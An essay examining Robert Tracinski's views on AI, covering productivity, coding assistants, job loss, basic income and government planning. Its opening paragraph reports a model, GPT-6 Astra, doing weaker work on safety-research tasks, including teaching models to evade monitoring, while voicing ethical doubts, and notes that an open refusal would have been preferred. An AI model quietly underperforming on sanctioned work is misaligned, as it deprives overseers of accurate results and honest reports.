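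Tracinski could point out that the weaker results went along with the model's ethical doubts, and that the human writing it was trained on contains many such doubts. OpenAI thought that an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitoring. A drop from 16% to 10% on coding tasks is also far from a revolt. He could say that the model was still a rock rolling downhill, along a slope that OpenAI had shaped unintentionally, and the results don't refute that. But he had told people to judge the danger by the motives of those who build and use AI, and the staff who gave GPT-6 Astra these tasks wanted the safety research done.

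## A programmer with an AI assistant: work, growth and who should direct progress

If machines will always be tools, their importance depends on how much people can do with them, and Tracinski expects a great deal. He told The Atlas Society's 2022 panel that AI could be the next general-purpose technology, one that raises productivity across most of the economy. He had read that such technologies are very rare and that the last was electrification, which began in the 1880s and was nearly complete by the 1920s. Electrification changed how factories ran and what people had in their kitchens, and it let them power radios.

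He had been less impressed a few years earlier. In *Why the Right Should Fight for the Future of Technology*, an Intercollegiate Studies Institute essay from his time as editor of RealClearFuture, he wrote that AI, "despite its fancy name", just meant advanced ways of getting computers to recognise patterns. He expected it to automate dozens of routine tasks.

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg popularised the term in a 1995 paper, *General Purpose Technologies*. By their definition, such a technology spreads through many industries, keeps improving and leads those industries to invent new things. Their main example was the semiconductor, and economists who use the term generally count computing too. That makes computing the nearest precedent for AI, and a more modest one than electricity. Output per hour in the United States grew by about 1.5% a year from the early 1970s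 to the mid-1990s, then by nearly 3% a year for about a decade, before slowing again. Over ten years, growth of 1.5% a year raises output per hour by 16%, while 3% a year raises it by 34%. A second boom of that size would be welcome, but it would not transform daily life as electricity did.

Electricity was also slow to raise productivity. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), by the economic historian Paul David, describes how factory owners first replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The large gains came in the 1920s, after they had put a small motor on each machine and rearranged the factory floor. So Tracinski could still be right even if productivity figures are weak in the first years of AI.

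### Frozen and liquid intelligence

Tracinski ranks AI with electricity because he sees it as a third stage of automation. In the first stage, an engineer designs a machine for one task, such as a steam-powered loom. In the second, the machine can be reprogrammed, like a computer-controlled cutter that cuts any shape its operator enters. In the third, the machine writes its own code and learns new tasks. He gave Schofield and Lindeskog the example of a factory that presses a part with one groove and now wants two. At present, a person has to redesign the machine, but with AI, someone would ask for the second groove and the machine would redesign itself.

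Tracinski described the change by extending an image from Rand's *Atlas Shrugged*. She called the machine "the frozen form of a living intelligence", because somebody has worked out how to do a task and fixed that knowledge in metal. He describes AI as human intelligence "in liquid form", because a liquid takes the shape of its container.

The image works well for a program that adapts code people have already written, but less well for a machine that finds a method nobody taught it. The inventor of a loom could explain what every part was for. DeepSeek's researchers gave R1-Zero no worked examples of reasoning, yet it learned to go back over its steps. Their intelligence went into setting up the training, a much less direct connection than the one Rand had in mind.

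### Twice as much work, or ten times

Tracinski thought the third stage was closest in programming. His example was GitHub Copilot, an assistant built on an OpenAI model. A programmer describes part of a program in plain English and Copilot writes the code. Tracinski said programmers could do twice as much work in the same time with it, and perhaps three or ten times as much with later versions, but they would still have to test the result.

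How much an AI assistant helps depends on how much of the job it speeds up. Suppose a programmer spends 40% of her week writing code and the rest in meetings, designing, testing and finding out what the customer wants. If she writes code twice as fast, coding takes 20% of the week. She now finishes a week's work in 80% of a week, so her output rises by 25%. If coding took no time, the other 60% would remain and her output would rise by only two thirds. To do ten times as much, she would have to cut the total time her work takes by 90%, including most of the meetings and testing.

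Tracinski's "twice as much" probably came from an experiment whose first results GitHub published in September 2022. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues gave the full account in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023). They hired 95 freelance programmers and asked them to write a simple web server as fast as they could. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and those without it took 161, so Copilot made programmers about 2.3 times as fast. Several of the researchers worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft, but the bigger limitation is that the task was nearly all coding, on a small new program. The result therefore applies only to the 40% of the week spent coding.

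METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested more ordinary work in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). It gave 16 developers 246 real tasks from large projects they already knew well, and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer with AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had cut it by 20%, so a programmer's own estimate of the time saved is weak evidence.

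METR ran a second trial with newer tools and reported on it in February 2026. The developers who had returned from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, although the margin of error was wide enough that there may have been no gain. Many developers were holding back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, which kept some of the tasks where it helped most out of the trial. METR thought the true gain was probably larger.

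Some jobs have gone well beyond Tracinski's tenfold figure. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), by Jarred Sumner, describes moving Bun, a large software project, to the programming language Rust. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, ported about 535,000 lines in 11 days with one engineer supervising. A person translating 1,000 lines a day would have needed more than two working years.

This was possible partly because porting is nearly all coding. The old program already defines what the new one should do, and the engineer can test the new one against it. Most software projects, by contrast, start with a customer who is not sure what she wants. Tracinski's guess of ten times must have sounded wild in February 2023, but it was still too low for this kind of work.

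### Which work is left for people

In The Atlas Society's 2021 talk, Tracinski said a lot of white-collar work that requires a college degree is "really just complicated form filling". LegalZoom, a website that asks customers a long list of questions and produces a will or the papers to set up a company, already does some of what lawyers did. He expected AI to take over more of this kind of work and people to move to work that needs thought. On the panel, he said people would still have to decide "what should the AI be doing, why should it be doing it?"

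Tracinski once challenged his Twitter followers to name one job that automation had eliminated in over two hundred years. They suggested candlemakers, but companies such as Yankee Candle still employ thousands of people. They also suggested sawyers, who cut logs into planks by hand, but he had recently talked to one who took a mobile sawmill from customer to customer. Typesetters are gone, but he regards web designers as their successors.

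The record is nearly as good as he thinks. The economist James Bessen found that of the 270 occupations in the 1950 US census, automation had eliminated only one, lift operator. But an occupation can survive while most of its workers lose their jobs. The American steel industry produced about as much steel in 2005 as in 1962 with 75% fewer workers, a loss of 400,000 jobs, according to a 2015 paper cited by The Journalist's Resource. There are still steelworkers, so the industry would pass Tracinski's test. And a typesetter who lost his job at fifty probably did not become a web designer.

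Tracinski argues that displaced workers find other work because automation makes everyone else richer. He calls this "Say's law of robots", after the French economist Jean-Baptiste Say. If one person on an island grows oranges and the other grows apples, the first can get apples only by trading oranges, so what people produce is also their demand for what others produce. Tracinski connects this with an effect named after the economist William Baumol. A string quartet needs as many players and as much time to perform a piece as it did centuries ago, but musicians earn far more now because they could take other jobs, which pay better because other workers produce more. He expects automation to raise the pay of musicians, masseurs and anyone else whose customers want a human.

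This depends on the musicians having other jobs to go to. Suppose an economy has 100 workers. Ninety make goods worth 10 each, and ten are musicians, who also earn 10 because they could work in the factory instead. Then machines take over the factory and make ten times as much, worth 9,000, all of which goes to the machines' owners. The 90 factory workers now have to compete with the musicians for their kind of work. If the owners spend 5% of their income on it, the 100 workers share 450 and get 4.5 each, less than half of what they earned before. If the owners spend 20%, the workers get 18 each. The break-even point is about 11%. Everyone could gain, as Tracinski says, but that depends on who owns the machines and what the owners want to buy, and Say's law doesn't determine either.

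Tracinski would reject the example because he does not think machines can take over all the other work. He expects the conceptual part to stay with people. *TasteVal* (October 2026), by Jaffe and Sherburn, tests that fairly directly. They gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a separate coding agent, the same throughout, did the routine work of running them. Jaffe and Sherburn compared it with the best attempt on each task from a pool of 24 human experts. Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently, so it would have needed about 43 hours of computer time where the best expert needed 100. That efficiency had doubled roughly every three months since December 2025.

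Choosing which experiment to run next is more than paper-shuffling. Tracinski can still say that people supplied the "why", because they picked the eight tasks and decided what would count as success. But one person can decide the purpose of a great deal of research, so research will not employ many people if that is the only part left for them.

Figures for the first years after ChatGPT's release showed little sign of mass unemployment. Humlum and Vestergaard, in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), matched surveys of 25,000 Danish workers with official records of their jobs and pay. They ruled out average effects of more than 1% on earnings or hours. American output per hour grew by more than 2% in both 2024 and 2025, faster than in most of the 2010s, but AI is only one possible reason.

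Using American payroll records, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed jobs since late 2022. Employment of older workers in the same jobs had held steady or grown. All these figures predate the agents of 2026, so they are weak evidence of how such agents will affect employment.

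The drop among the young bears on Tracinski's advice to keep learning. He told the panel that people can no longer rely for the rest of their lives on the skills they learned by 18. That is sensible, but people often learn the conceptual part of a job by doing the routine part. A new lawyer reads hundreds of cases looking for precedents, and after a few years she can tell which ones matter. If AI reads the cases, law firms will need another way to train new lawyers, and they may not want to pay for it.

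Stephen Hicks worried more than Tracinski about people who will not adapt. He told the panel that a great many would fail to make the transition and would become a political force. He also cited a McKinsey study as finding that new technology had created 2.6 jobs for each one it destroyed since about 1880. He may have misremembered, since McKinsey published the same ratio in 2011 for the effect of the internet, based on a survey of small and medium-sized businesses.

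### Why he rejects a basic income

Some people who build AI expect it to replace human work entirely. The New Republic's *The Left-Wing Policy That AI Evangelists Suddenly Love* (2025) describes Mechanize, a company whose founders want to automate the whole workforce within 30 years. One of them, Tamay Besiroglu, expects "radical abundance" and a universal basic income for those who lose their jobs. A universal basic income is a regular government payment to everyone, whether or not they work.

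Tracinski had attacked the idea of a basic income in 2021, when its best-known American advocate was the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang. Tracinski called it "democratized aristocracy". Alexis de Tocqueville had observed that European aristocrats looked down on work while Americans respected it, and Tracinski thinks a basic income would spread the aristocrats' attitude to everybody. He predicted that society would divide into a few ambitious people who run the machines and a large group who drift into idleness, without skills or the habit of work. He compared the second group to the residents of Cabrini-Green, a notorious public housing project in Chicago, though he granted that their flats would be nicer.

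A large American trial found a much smaller effect. In a 2024 paper, Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues compared 1,000 people with low incomes who received $1,000 a month for three years with 2,000 who received $50. The first group worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week, and their labour market participation was two percentage points lower. Tracinski was right about the direction, but people who know that the money will stop in three years have a good reason to keep their jobs, so the trial cannot rule out a bigger effect from a permanent payment.

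His other argument is that a basic income would sacrifice growth. If a government had introduced one 150 years ago, he said, it might have been able to keep people at the living standard of 1880, but they would have given up everything invented since, including things they could not have known they wanted. This assumes that people would stop inventing. A government could also set the payment as a share of national income, so that it rose with growth. And if AI does much of the research, as *TasteVal* suggests it could, growth would depend less on most people having jobs. Tracinski doesn't expect that to happen. If it did, advice to keep learning would not provide an income for people whose work nobody wants to buy, and he would need another answer for them.

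### Who should direct progress

Tracinski also distrusts governments that try to plan innovation, because forecasts such as those for self-driving cars fail so often. On the 2022 panel he described the cars as "little demonstration projects here and there", which is now out of date. By the end of 2025, Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, was carrying paying passengers without a driver in five American metropolitan areas, including Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. Trucks are further behind. Aurora began driverless freight runs between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025, but within weeks it put an observer back in the cab at the truck manufacturer's request.

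The writer who expected truck drivers to lose their jobs was badly wrong, since the United States still had more than two million of them in 2024. A December 2016 White House report, which the Journalist's Resource also describes, forecast that self-driving vehicles would replace two to three million American drivers over 15 years. That period does not end until about 2031. Self-driving cars did arrive, though later than predicted, and a missed date is poor evidence that a technology will never work.

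Unpredictability is also a problem for Tracinski's own claims about the future. He said in 2021 that connecting brains seamlessly to computers would take a hundred years, and in 2023 that there are things machines will never be able to do. If nobody can tell in advance what will work, it is hard to see how he can rule anything out. He bases the second claim on his philosophy of mind rather than on a forecast, so it is only as strong as that philosophy.

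His example of failed planning is Ira Magaziner, an adviser to Bill Clinton who believed that government should choose which technologies to support. Tracinski told the panel that Magaziner had asked Congress for massive funding for cold fusion the year before Clinton's election in 1992. Magaziner actually testified in April 1989, a month after two chemists at the University of Utah announced that they had produced nuclear fusion in a tabletop device at room temperature. He spoke as a consultant for the university, which wanted $25 million. Other laboratories could not reproduce the result, and by November an expert panel had told the Department of Energy that the evidence was not convincing.

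Magaziner did back a technology that failed, but Congress did not provide the $25 million. Self-driving cars are a better example of what a government can do. In 2004 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, offered $1 million for the robot vehicle that drove itself fastest across about 140 miles of desert. None got further than eight miles. DARPA doubled the prize for a second race in 2005, and five vehicles finished a course of similar length. Sebastian Thrun, who led the winning team, went on to start the Google project that became Waymo. DARPA chose the goal and let the teams compete over how to reach it, so it didn't have to know which approach would work.

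In his essay for the Intercollegiate Studies Institute, Tracinski applies the same distrust of planners to regulation. He argues that technology companies thrive where nobody has yet regulated them, and he praises Uber and Airbnb for exploiting loopholes in outdated rules. By the time officials have finished suing a company over its monopoly on web browsers, he writes, browsers will have become irrelevant. Browsers are a bad example, because the American government sued Microsoft over them in 1998 and was still in court over them in 2024, when it asked a judge to make Google sell its browser, Chrome. Nobody in that case thought Chrome was irrelevant, though the judge refused the request in 2025.

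The essay and the three talks all predate March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter to ask AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. They also predate the European Union's AI Act and most of the boom in AI investment. Tracinski generally favors leaving inventors alone in these works, but we can't tell from them what he thinks of the letter, the Act or the boom.

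Unpredictability is a good argument against detailed rules. An official who wrote a law for AI in 2016, when Tracinski thought it was pattern recognition, would have regulated the wrong thing. Unpredictability is a weaker argument against making companies pay for the harm they cause, because a court can decide liability after the harm occurs. Hicks told the panel that insurance caused a big part of the delay to self-driving cars, since nobody had settled who would be liable for a crash. A clear rule might have shortened that delay.

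The case for precaution depends on how bad a mistake could be. When many people try different things and most fail, society can keep what works and forget the rest, provided each failure hurts only a few people. If a single failure could hurt everybody, having many separate developers makes things worse. If 20 companies each have an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. Tracinski would say the true figure for AI is close to zero, because machines want nothing. But then his case against precaution depends on his account of motivation, and the unpredictability of innovation adds nothing to it.
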